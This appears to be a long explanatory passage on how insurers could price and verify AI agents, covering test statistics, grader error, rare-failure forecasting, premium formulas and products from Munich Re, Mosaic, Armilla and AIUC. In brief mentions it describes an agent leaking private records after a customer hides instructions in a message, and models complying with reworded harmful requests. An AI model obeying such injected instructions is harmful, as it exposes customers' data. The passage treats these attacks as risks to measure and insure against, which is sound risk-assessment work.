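| 5,000 scenarios, one test each | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 scenarios, 5 variants each | 1,667 | 0.18% |
| 100 scenarios, 50 variants each | 196 | 1.5% |
| 10 scenarios, 500 variants each | 20 | 14% |

These bounds are approximate, because the formula describes the spread of an average and wasn't designed for a run of zeros. A bigger practical problem is that the verifier can't estimate r from a test with no failures, because r depends on whether failures come in clusters. The verifier has to take r from tests of similar agents that did fail, or assume a cautious value. An insurer told of "5,000 simulations" should therefore ask how many different scenarios they came from.

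Variants of a test can still add information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning the same, and estimated how often several other models would comply. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had a probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer, compared with 19% for the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings. Although 19% is the worst case, it suggests that the correlation between variants can be far below 1, at least for refusals of harmful requests. By contrast, an agent reading an out-of-date refund policy will probably make the same mistake however the customer phrases the question.

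### Mistakes by the grader

So far we have assumed that every failure is recorded correctly. With thousands of transcripts to check, the verifier will probably use an AI grader, which will miss some real failures and flag some good answers. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it does not flag.

Suppose the grader flags 75 of the 5,000 conversations, or 1.5%. Some are real failures and the rest are false alarms:

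flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the true rate is 0.005/0.89, or about 0.56%. That corresponds to 28 real failures, of which the grader caught 25, plus 50 false alarms. If the specificity is half a percentage point lower, at 98.5%, the numerator is zero and false alarms alone account for every flag, so the estimate falls from 28 failures to none.

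The verifier also has to estimate the grader's specificity, by having people grade some of the same answers. If the grader wrongly flags two of 200 good answers, its estimated specificity is 99%, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The agent's true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%. To estimate specificity to within a quarter of a percentage point, people would have to grade about 6,000 good answers, more than the whole test contains.

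*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes uncertainty from both the grader and the test. In one of its examples, about 200 human-graded answers are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of that width may be enough to compare two chatbots that answer 70% and 85% of questions correctly, but it is too wide to measure a failure rate below 1%.

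The same floor appeared in practice in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers. Its classifier for finding similar pairs of review items correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. Whenever the classifier flagged less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the study set the corrected estimate of the share of similar pairs to zero. An insurer using a grader of that quality couldn't tell an agent that fails in 1% of conversations from one that never fails.

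When failures are rare, it takes less work to have people review only the flagged answers. In the example, they would read 75 transcripts and confirm 25 failures. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 28 again, and the false-alarm rate no longer matters. The verifier still needs to know what share of failures the grader misses, but an error in that figure affects the estimate less. If the sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 28 to 31.

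Measuring a grader's accuracy once and reusing the figures for every client is risky, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler scored graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, the same grader scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one case, applying a shared correction to two models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. A grader tested on one shop's agent may therefore need fresh human checks before anyone uses it to compare that agent with a competitor's.

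### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three uses only the results of the current test. An insurer that has already examined forty similar refund agents can use Bayesian statistics to combine what it learned from them, called the prior, with the results of the new test.

The easiest way to think of a prior is as a number of imaginary tests. Suppose the insurer expects a failure rate of 1% and gives that belief the same weight as 100 tests. It then starts with one imaginary failure in 100. After 300 clean tests it has one failure in 400, so its new estimate is 0.25%. In general:

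estimate = (prior failures + observed failures) / (prior tests + observed tests)

With this prior, the insurer can also be 95% sure, after the 300 tests, that the failure rate is below about 0.75%. The rule of three's bound of 1% means only that a system with a higher failure rate would rarely get through 300 tests without failing. It doesn't give the probability that the rate is below 1%.

The weight of the prior matters a great deal. The table shows three insurers that all initially expect a failure rate of 1%, but with different degrees of confidence.

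| Prior of 1%, worth | After 300 clean tests | After 30,000 clean tests | After 30 failures in 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 0.10% |
| 100 tests | 0.25% | 0.003% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 tests | 0.77% | 0.03% | 0.13% |

After 300 clean tests, the highest of the three estimates is 24 times the lowest, and after 30,000 the ratio has grown to almost 100. All three estimates are small by then, but the difference between 0.0003% and 0.03% still matters to an insurer covering millions of conversations. The insurers come close to agreeing only once the agent has failed a few times, so the estimate for a very good system always depends partly on the prior.

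Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that expert judgement will probably always play an important part in claims about reliability. That seems right, but it also lets a company that wants cheap insurance argue for an overly optimistic prior. An insurer can protect itself by basing its prior on how earlier agents performed and writing it down before it sees the test results.

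Even with a neutral prior, thousands of clean tests give an insurer limited assurance. Suppose the insurer starts by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 5,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 5,000 conversations are also clean is 5,001/10,001, or about 50%. A shop with a million conversations a year has 5,000 in less than two days.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

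Aerospace engineers faced the same limits decades ago, with much stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure rate would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. They would need many more failures to estimate the failure rate precisely.

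Engineers can't avoid the wait by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as they repair it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. When they extended the trend, the program met the requirement after 23 repairs. But testers can't fix a bug before they find it, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea that several separately written programs could check one another, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently. The same doubt applies when a company has a second AI model check the first. If each misses one case in 1,000, together they miss one in a million only if their misses are independent.

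Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art. Littlewood later wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

These limits matter less to an insurer of refund agents, because a shop doesn't need aircraft-grade reliability and a chat agent is easier to test quickly. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely run more than ten copies of an expensive flight system, and they acknowledged that software which gets few inputs and can be tested quickly escapes much of the problem. A verifier can run thousands of copies of a chat agent at once. If a simulated conversation costs ten cents, a figure chosen only for illustration, 30,000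 tests without a failure cost $3,000 and establish a failure rate below one in 10,000. The classic results rule out showing a rate below one in a billion, which would take three billion such tests and cost $300 million.

Self-driving cars fall in between. In a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. The rule of three again gives this figure, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

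They also calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. At the human death rate, that distance would produce about 96 deaths. A participant in a 2025 discussion among safety engineers asked why anyone would test with only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. More cars would shorten the test, but they would be on public roads, and the test would still work by counting deaths. Strigini, quoted by Derek Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended the underlying inference and said its main assumption is that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout. Developers update AI agents far too often for a 14-year test of them to be of much use.

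Less serious harm is much easier to measure than deaths, though an insurer has to pay for both. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so a car could show that it matches this rate by driving just under four million miles without an injury.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

All the methods above record each test as a pass or a failure. This loses information because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on a later attempt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

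In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden probabilities to predict failures across far more requests than they tested. For each request in a small test set, they estimate the probability p of a bad answer. They then take the ten riskiest requests, plot them on a scale where risk tends to grow along a straight line, and extend the line.

The method assumes that −ln p for the riskiest request, where p is its chance of getting a bad answer, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has −ln p = 8, or a 0.03% chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has −ln p = 4, or 1.8%. The value has halved, so it should halve again with each further tenfold increase, to 2 (14%) for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1 (37%) for the riskiest in 100,000. A verifier that tried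 each of the 1,000 requests once might well have seen no failures.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% did, and some very large misses raised the average error to about fiftyfold. The average error was only about 1.5-fold in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key word, rather than one exact sentence. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

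A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is much less useful to an insurer, because an error of that size can turn a $40,000 expected loss into $400,000. The forecasts also assume that requests in the test come from the same source as requests in actual use, and the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method works only if the line stays straight beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. If one request in 100,000 uses a trick that none of the 1,000 tested requests used, the line describes only the harmless majority. They took real user prompts that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word.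 The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They propose training models so that the line fits better, and in a game where a model has to guard a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Insurers might like models that fail predictably, but Schwarzer and Niekum have tried this training only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

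The other main approach is to provoke rare failures and then correct the estimate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers, and reduce the weight of each one according to how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, the unsafe version might give 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, each 1,000 times less likely from the original. Those 50 count as 0.05 of an answer, so the original's estimated failure rate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The original would most likely produce no harmful answers in 500 attempts. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer attempts.

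This requires access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents its model can't provide. It also gives the risk only for a particular request, so the verifier still has to know which requests customers send. The estimate can't be more accurate than the grader. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers will hide a failure rate of one in 10,000, because the false alarms will far outnumber the real failures.

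The unsafe version must also fail in the same way as the original. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method that gradually blends the two models, gives an example where it doesn't. Suppose the unsafe model insults people by calling them "numbskull", while the original more often says "buffoon". Blending in the unsafe model makes "numbskull" more common but doesn't help measure how often the original says "buffoon", so the method can greatly underestimate the rate of insults. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model. Its method starts many answers with the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to go wrong, though it still needs the model's internal signals to pick them.

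For even rarer failures, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several estimation methods on tiny models, using events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often found no example and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another tended to overestimate. The paper suggests that an overestimate may be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks. An insurer would surely prefer it to zero too, but an insurer that always overestimates will lose its careful customers to competitors. Verifiers cannot yet sell any of these methods as a routine service for a customer-service agent that uses tools and has long conversations.

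### The failure that costs the most

A failure rate counts all failures equally, but their costs can differ enormously. Suppose the shop's agent has two faults. It wrongly gives away $50 in one of every 1,000 conversations. It also sends thousands of people's private records to a stranger in one of every million, which costs the shop $500,000. Over a million conversations, the 1,000 small mistakes cost $50,000 in total, a tenth as much as the one large mistake.

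A test of 5,000 conversations would probably find about five of the small mistakes. It would have a 99.5% chance of finding no data leak, so the verifier would report a failure rate of 0.1% and an average cost of $50 per failure. Both figures would describe the test accurately, but an insurer that multiplied them would miss ten-elevenths of the expected loss. The rule of three does cover the leak, but its upper bound is too high to be useful, since it allows up to 600 leaks in a million conversations, which would cost $300 million.

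More testing helps only slowly. The verifier would need about ten million conversations to see ten leaks, and ten would still be a small sample for estimating the average cost of a leak. Long before that, the verifier would have measured the small mistakes almost perfectly.

Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to estimate severity from other sources. A data leak caused by an AI agent probably costs about as much as one caused by an employee, and insurers have plenty of claims from employee leaks. Trout and colleagues also expect red teaming to put an upper limit on severity, but a later attacker may find something the team missed, and some leaks happen without any attacker. A limit built into the system, like a $500 cap that the payment system enforces, is more reliable. Similarly, if the agent's database connection can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, the agent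 can't send thousands of records to a stranger. A verifier can check that restriction directly, without waiting for the one-in-a-million conversation that would cause a leak.

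## How does a test result become a premium, a limit or a payout rule?

A verifier's report on the shop's refund agent might contain a failure count, a list of what the red team got it to do, and notes on who can change the agent. An insurer can use the report for six decisions, and a finding that settles one may be useless for another.

| Decision | Useful finding | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
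| Whether to offer cover | A fault too serious to insure | Refuse until the agent can no longer open strangers' records |
| Price | The failure rate in ordinary use | Charge more for a rate of 0.2% than for 0.1% |
| Limit | The largest loss the agent could cause | Offer a higher limit if the payment system caps refunds at $500 |
| Exclusions | Uses the verifier didn't test, or causes that could hit many shops together | Leave out conversations in Spanish |
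| Conditions | Safeguards that the good result depended on | Require an employee to keep approving large refunds |
| Payout rule | A measure that both sides can check later | Pay if more than 1% of refunds in a quarter are wrong |

A certificate helps mainly with the first decision. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent trading securities for a brokerage and an agent summarising documents inside a law firm could have the same certificate, model and safeguards, but the chance of a claim and its likely size would still differ greatly.

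An insurer can also base some of these decisions on the agent's permissions, before anyone runs a test. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should be able to do at most two of three risky things: read untrusted material, open private data, and either send messages outside the company or make important changes. The shop's agent does all three, because it reads whatever customers write, looks up their orders and pays them. An insurer that applied the rule strictly would refuse to cover the shop, but a more flexible one might accept the agent if an employee approved more of its payments.

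Exclusions are harder to enforce than to write. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses that come from the underlying model, to limit accumulation risk. But suppose the shop's agent invents a refund rule. The shop could blame its own out-of-date policy document, which the insurance covers, while the insurer could blame the model, which is excluded. To settle the dispute, somebody would have to send the same question to the model without the shop's instructions and documents and see whether it makes the same mistake. That requires complete logs, so an insurer that wants this exclusion should first check that the shop keeps them.

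Limits depend on how the policy counts losses. Suppose the agent tells 300 customers about the same invented rule, each is owed $400, and the shop pays the first $1,000 of each loss. The insurer pays nothing if the policy counts these as 300 losses, but $119,000 if it counts them as one loss of $120,000. Trout and colleagues recommend that contracts specify what makes AI errors count as a single loss. Testing several variants of each scenario can help, since it shows whether one fault tends to produce a single bad answer or hundreds.

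### A worked price

Suppose the shop's agent handles 200,000 requests a year and the verifier found 5 failures in 5,000 ordinary test conversations, a rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the insurer believes one failure in 50 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $2,000.

200,000 × 0.1% = 200 failures

200 / 50 = 4 claims

4 × $2,000 = $8,000 expected loss

If 60% of the premium goes to paying claims and the rest covers costs and profit, expected claims of $8,000 require a premium of $8,000 / 0.6, or about $13,300.

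The test is much less precise than this price suggests. The 95% interval for 5 failures in 5,000 runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, and the premium moves with it:

| | Failures a year | Claims a year | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 65 | 1.3 | $2,600 | $4,300 |
| Best estimate | 200 | 4 | $8,000 | $13,300 |
| Top of the interval | 466 | 9.3 | $18,700 | $31,100 |

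An insurer could narrow the range by paying for more tests. If the verifier ran 50,000 conversations and found 50 failures, the premium would lie between about $9,900 and $17,600. But at the ten cents a conversation assumed earlier, those tests would cost $5,000, more than a third of the premium. An insurer of a single shop would probably accept the wider range. An insurer of hundreds of shops that use similar agents could narrow it more cheaply by pooling their results.

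The test also doesn't measure how many failures lead to claims. That depends on whether customers notice the mistake, whether they complain, and whether the shop settles with them before involving the insurer. If one failure in 20 led to a claim instead of one in 50, the premium would be $33,300, above the top of the range in the table. Insurers have little data on this rate for AI, so it may well be the least reliable number in the calculation.

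Even if every input is right, the number of claims will vary by chance. If claims average four a year, the insurer should expect seven or more in about one year in nine, and seven claims cost more than the whole premium. Insuring many shops makes total claims more predictable, as long as the shops' agents don't fail together.

### The premium formula, term by term

Trout and colleagues give a formula that extends the same calculation:

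premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

They call the formula schematic and give no numbers for it. The first three terms are the expected loss from the worked example. The next three are multipliers, and a value of 1 leaves the price unchanged.

| Term | Meaning | What tests can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of an incident | Red teaming suggests how bad a failure could be, but the average cost has to come from past incidents, including ones without AI |
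| Probability | Chance of an incident per unit of use | Performance evaluations measure failures, which the insurer then has to convert into incidents |
| Exposure | Amount of use | Almost nothing; usage records supply it |
| System specification | Features and safeguards that go with higher or lower risk | A verifier can confirm that a safeguard exists and try to get past it |
| Sector | Where the company uses the agent | Nothing |
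| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for losses that many policyholders could suffer together | Very little, if the verifier tests one policyholder at a time |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium that the insurer keeps | Nothing |

The worked example fits the formula only if the "profit margin" is 40% and includes salaries, commissions and other costs as well as profit. If the insurer then lowers the price by 10% for good safeguards and raises it by 20% for the risk of shared losses, the price becomes $8,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 / 0.6, or $14,400.

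Exposure might be the easiest term to improve. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get usage figures directly from the companies that supply the models, much as some car insurers record how far and how well their customers drive. If the shop had 200,000 requests, its premium would then be based on that number, and light users would stop paying for heavy ones.

The system specification multiplier covers features whose effect on losses is hard to measure. For example, some defences against prompt injection separate instructions from data in a way that guarantees certain attacks will fail, while others only try to recognise an attack. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less for systems with the guarantee. But an insurer has to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If the verifier tested the agent with its filters on, the measured failure rate already includes their benefit, and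 a separate discount for the filters would reward the shop again. It makes more sense to use this multiplier for things the test couldn't measure, such as how carefully the shop controls changes to the agent.

The sector multiplier can also count the same risk twice. A wrong answer from a financial adviser's AI agent may cost more than one from a shop's, but an insurer that has already included financial claims in its severity estimate shouldn't raise the premium again for the same reason.

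Trout and colleagues think that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or that insurers can manage it through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly. They consider accumulation the most uncertain term.

### Performance guarantees

In the worked example, the test result affects the price, and policyholders then make claims in the usual way. In a performance guarantee, the insurer writes a performance measure into the contract and pays if the system falls short of it. Munich Re sold its first policy of this type in 2018, for a fraud-detection model, and now calls the product aiSure.

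The buyer is often a company that sells an AI system and promises its customers a certain accuracy. If the system falls short, the company has to compensate them, and Munich Re reimburses the company. Munich Re also insures businesses against the failures of models they use themselves. It gives the example of a bank that wants a model to value properties before it lends against them, and would lose money if the valuations were too high.

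**Reviewing how the developer built the model.** According to Prosiegel's *Insuring AI*, a presentation from Munich Re's underwriting team, the reviewers look at the business problem, data preparation, training, and the arrangements for monitoring and updates. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists unrepresentative training data and data drift as risks to look for. For example, a fraud model trained on one country's card payments may have an excellent record and still do badly in another.

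The parties have to choose a metric, which for fraud detection could be the share of fraudulent transactions that the model catches. This metric isn't enough, since a model that flagged every transaction would catch all the fraud but be useless to a bank. The parties also have to agree on how the customer will use the model. Michael Berger of Munich Re told Emerj that the insurer can't guarantee performance outside the uses it has specified with the provider.

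Tests of generative AI must be defined in much more detail. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* recommends tying the evaluation to one task, restricting the topics and format of the questions, and writing down exactly what counts as a false or harmful answer. Invented answers can then be counted as errors, in the same way as missed cases of fraud.

Munich Re tests a model by comparing its past predictions with what happened. According to Prosiegel, the team examines stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. A model that caught 98.5% of fraud every month is safer to insure than one that alternated between 97% and 100%, even though both average 98.5%. In Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, Berger said that the team estimates both the probability and the severity of underperformance, and that the premium depends on how robust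 the model is.

**Setting the threshold.** Suppose a model has caught 98.5% of fraud in the past, and its developer wants to guarantee 98%. At a bank with 10,000 attempted frauds a year, the model should miss about 150, and the guarantee allows 200. If the model stays as good as it was, it will almost never miss more than 200 by chance, so the insurer is covering the risk that the model gets worse. At a small lender with 400 attempted frauds a year, the model should miss six, and the guarantee allows eight. Chance alone will break that guarantee in about 15% of years. The insurer could charge the developer more to cover the small lender's guarantee, or lower the threshold to 97%, which would reduce the chance of breaking it to under 1% a year.

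**Paying out.** Suppose the model's catch rate at the large bank falls to 97%. It misses 300 frauds, 100 more than the guarantee allows, and each missed fraud costs $300. The contract has to specify whether the insurer pays for the 100 extra frauds ($30,000) or for all 300 ($90,000). Prosiegel describes the cover as insuring "errors above expectation", which suggests the smaller sum. But Munich Re's white paper describes a guarantee to catch at least 99% of fraud and a payout "amounting to the losses incurred", which could mean either sum.

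Munich Re's list of questions describes a different arrangement, in which the developer guarantees to catch all fraud and Munich Re pays whenever the model misses one. Podcast notes from Data Science Conversations mention a 100% guarantee for a model that finds faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for one that prevents card fraud. Under a 100% guarantee, somebody pays for every mistake, so the premium has to include the mistakes the insurer expects. For the large bank's 150 expected misses, the premium would be $45,000 a year before any costs or profit.

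A payout can also depend on the size of an error. Barker, a company that values luxury goods used as security for loans, guarantees its valuations and pays the difference if they turn out wrong. Munich Re covers Barker for those payments.

Because the trigger is a measurement, nobody has to prove negligence or argue about what a customer was entitled to. Munich Re says the product suits errors that happen often and cost little each time. It is a poor match for the one-in-a-million data leak described earlier, because that leak could happen in a year when the agent's average performance was excellent.

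An insured product may run on somebody else's model. If that model gets worse, or Munich Re expects it to, the white paper allows the insurer to pause the guarantee, change the threshold or raise the fee. These options protect Munich Re from a risk it hasn't tested. But a pause would remove the client's cover just when failures become more likely, so buyers should check who can declare one and on what evidence.

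### Mosaic's version

In February 2026 the specialist insurer Mosaic began selling cover for AI developers in partnership with aiSure. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports that the initial limit is up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic underwrites and sells the cover, and Munich Re provides technical expertise and analysis.

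Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave examples of thresholds in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A developer might guarantee that a fraud-detection tool will catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions, that a quality-control system will find 95% of defects, or that a valuation model will come within 10% of the final sale price. Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each risk, starting from the guarantee the developer gave its customer. Before offering cover, it compares the model's past predictions with actual outcomes to see whether the guarantee is realistic.

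This works well for fraud, because cardholders usually report the frauds that were missed. The shop's refund agent has no such record of right and wrong answers, so someone would have to grade a sample of its conversations. If the contract allowed invented answers in 0.5% of conversations and an AI grader wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, the grader's errors alone would trigger a payout, even if the agent never invented an answer.

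Bertram also told The Royal Gazette that there is already claims experience with this type of cover, since Munich Re has sold it for years. That experience would be valuable evidence on whether the tests predict payouts, but he gave no figures for claims or premiums.

### Liability cover from Armilla

A shop worried about lawsuits needs liability cover, which pays when someone else makes a claim against it. Armilla, a managing general agent, announced a policy of this type in April 2025, underwritten by several Lloyd's underwriters including Chaucer (Armilla, 2025). According to Armilla's Lloyd's profile, independent evaluations of AI models help it underwrite accurately. Chaucer says the policy covers hallucinations, a model's decline over time, other departures from expected behaviour, and the cost of defending resulting claims.

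The amount at stake therefore depends on the court award or settlement, which a test can't measure. A test can still help decide whether the policy applies. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports Armilla's view that the policy would have covered the Air Canada case if the chatbot had performed significantly below expectations. *AI Insurance Emerges as Chatbot Failures Highlight New Liabilities* gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

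Read literally, these summaries describe cover with a large gap. A chatbot that was 95% accurate when Armilla assessed it, and still is, gives a wrong answer in one conversation in 20. If one of those answers leads to a lawsuit, the operator loses money even though the chatbot's performance hasn't fallen below expectations. The actual policy wording may be more generous, but a buyer would want to know whether it covers expected errors or only an increase in them, because that could decide a shop's claim over a single wrong answer.

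Armilla also arranges performance guarantees. Its *AI Insurance* describes one for MKIII, a company whose model helps banks and credit unions decide on loans. Armilla checked the model's performance, fairness and robustness and set up a warranty that pays if accuracy falls below the verified level.

Chaucer and Armilla have since launched a product that separates AI liability from cyber and technology cover. According to Armilla, the AI policy has its own limit and covers losses from a model's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. The separate limit stops a large AI claim from using up the money available for a data breach. But somebody will have to decide which policy covers a loss that comes from both the model's behaviour and an attack, such as when a dishonest customer hides instructions in a message and an AI agent sends out private records.

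### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs says that the voice agents it insured through AIUC-1 went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories and that these confirmed their robustness. Its announcement doesn't give the number of failures, the insurer's name, the limit or the price.

That is an average of about 417 tests per category. If the agents had passed all 417 in some category, and the tests were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.7%. But that bound applies to simulated attacks, not ordinary calls. The result could help the insurer decide whether to offer cover and understand what the worst failures look like, but the insurer would need other evidence to set a price per call.

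When AIUC launched, Insurance Journal (2025) reported the company's claim that the cost and availability of its cover depend directly on audit results, with better terms for safer systems. The article didn't quantify the difference. AIUC also claimed that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but this is the maximum across its business, and ElevenLabs's limit may be lower.

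Businesses that build agents on the ElevenLabs platform still need their own certificate, but ElevenLabs estimates that these agents are already up to 75% of the way to certification. One customer with an agent for property enquiries finished in four weeks.

### What a good result is worth

Older branches of insurance publish discounts for passing a check. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. Cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off premiums for customers with excellent security, such as extra login checks, software that detects intruders, and reliable backups.

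No AI insurer seems to have published a comparable figure. Munich Re says that a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium, AIUC says that audit results do, and Armilla stresses the accuracy of its evaluations. Mosaic explains how it chooses a threshold but not what a lower one would save. Each may have a detailed pricing model, which it would have good commercial reasons to keep private. But an operator deciding whether to spend money on safeguards can't find out in advance how much they would save it on insurance.

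The discounts in other industries are also small compared with the uncertainty in the shop's test. A 25% discount would take about $3,300 off the $13,300 premium, and a 40% discount about $5,300, while the bottom of the test's interval is $9,000 below the best estimate. A verifier would need more than 100,000 independent tests of each agent to have even a 50% chance of telling apart one that fails in 0.1% of conversations and one that fails in 0.075%.

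This may be why nuclear and cyber insurers base their discounts on engineering and controls. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a company has backups, whereas measuring a small difference in a low failure rate takes a very large sample. Trout and colleagues would like AI insurers to have a schedule like the one American property insurers use, which scores a community's fire protection on a scale up to 105.5 points. An agent's score would combine its safeguards, monitoring, stress-test results and governance. Insurers would still need claims data to work out how many dollars a point is worth.

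A discount of $3,300 a year also wouldn't pay for much prevention. It might cover a cap in the payment system that a programmer can add in a day, but not the wages of someone who approves refunds. For a small policy like the shop's, the insurer would probably achieve more by making the cheap safeguards a condition of cover than by offering a discount for them.

### Pricing each task from the agent's log

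An insurer could instead look at what the agent does in use. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating a price from the trace, the log of an agent's messages and actions during one task. This approach, called trace-economic underwriting, also uses information about the customer, because deleting a file causes no loss in a test environment but could ruin a business elsewhere.

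The method gives every action a score for irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. It multiplies that score by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it acted, and how clearly the logs would connect the action to a loss. It combines the results for all the actions into an estimated probability of failure, giving extra weight to the most dangerous actions. It then multiplies that probability by a loss that depends on the customer's assets and policy terms. Each step follows fixed rules, so a customer or claims adjuster can check it.

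In one example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then updates a company's live database, with $29,200 at stake. Six of its ten actions only read files. After the seventh action, an edit to the code, the estimated chance of failure is 5.9%. It rises to 22.6% when the agent changes the live database without a trial run. By the end, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. The premium is so much higher because it includes 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. The example shows the point at which a human check would be worth its cost, although few customers would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one task.

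Xu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated portfolios of 5,000 tasks each. The customers ranged from one that only looks up documents, with an average of $2,000 in assets at risk, to a financial operation with an average of $250,000. When every customer was charged the same price, it differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Basing the price on the customer, task and trace together reduced the error to $569.

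Under the flat price, the low-risk customers, who used agents for documents or web tasks, overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial operations received a subsidy of up to $55,000. When the simulation let the low-risk customers leave, they did, and the flat price rose towards the cost of insuring the financial customers who stayed. This is the adverse selection described earlier, but here the insurer could remove much of it just by asking what the customer does. A test of the underlying model wouldn't help, since all the customers used the same product.

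The large drop in error is due in large part to the simulation's design. For each task, the program chose a hidden probability of failure, then generated the agent's action scores from that probability with a little random noise. It calculated the "true" loss from the same probability, so the trace already contained the information needed to predict that loss.

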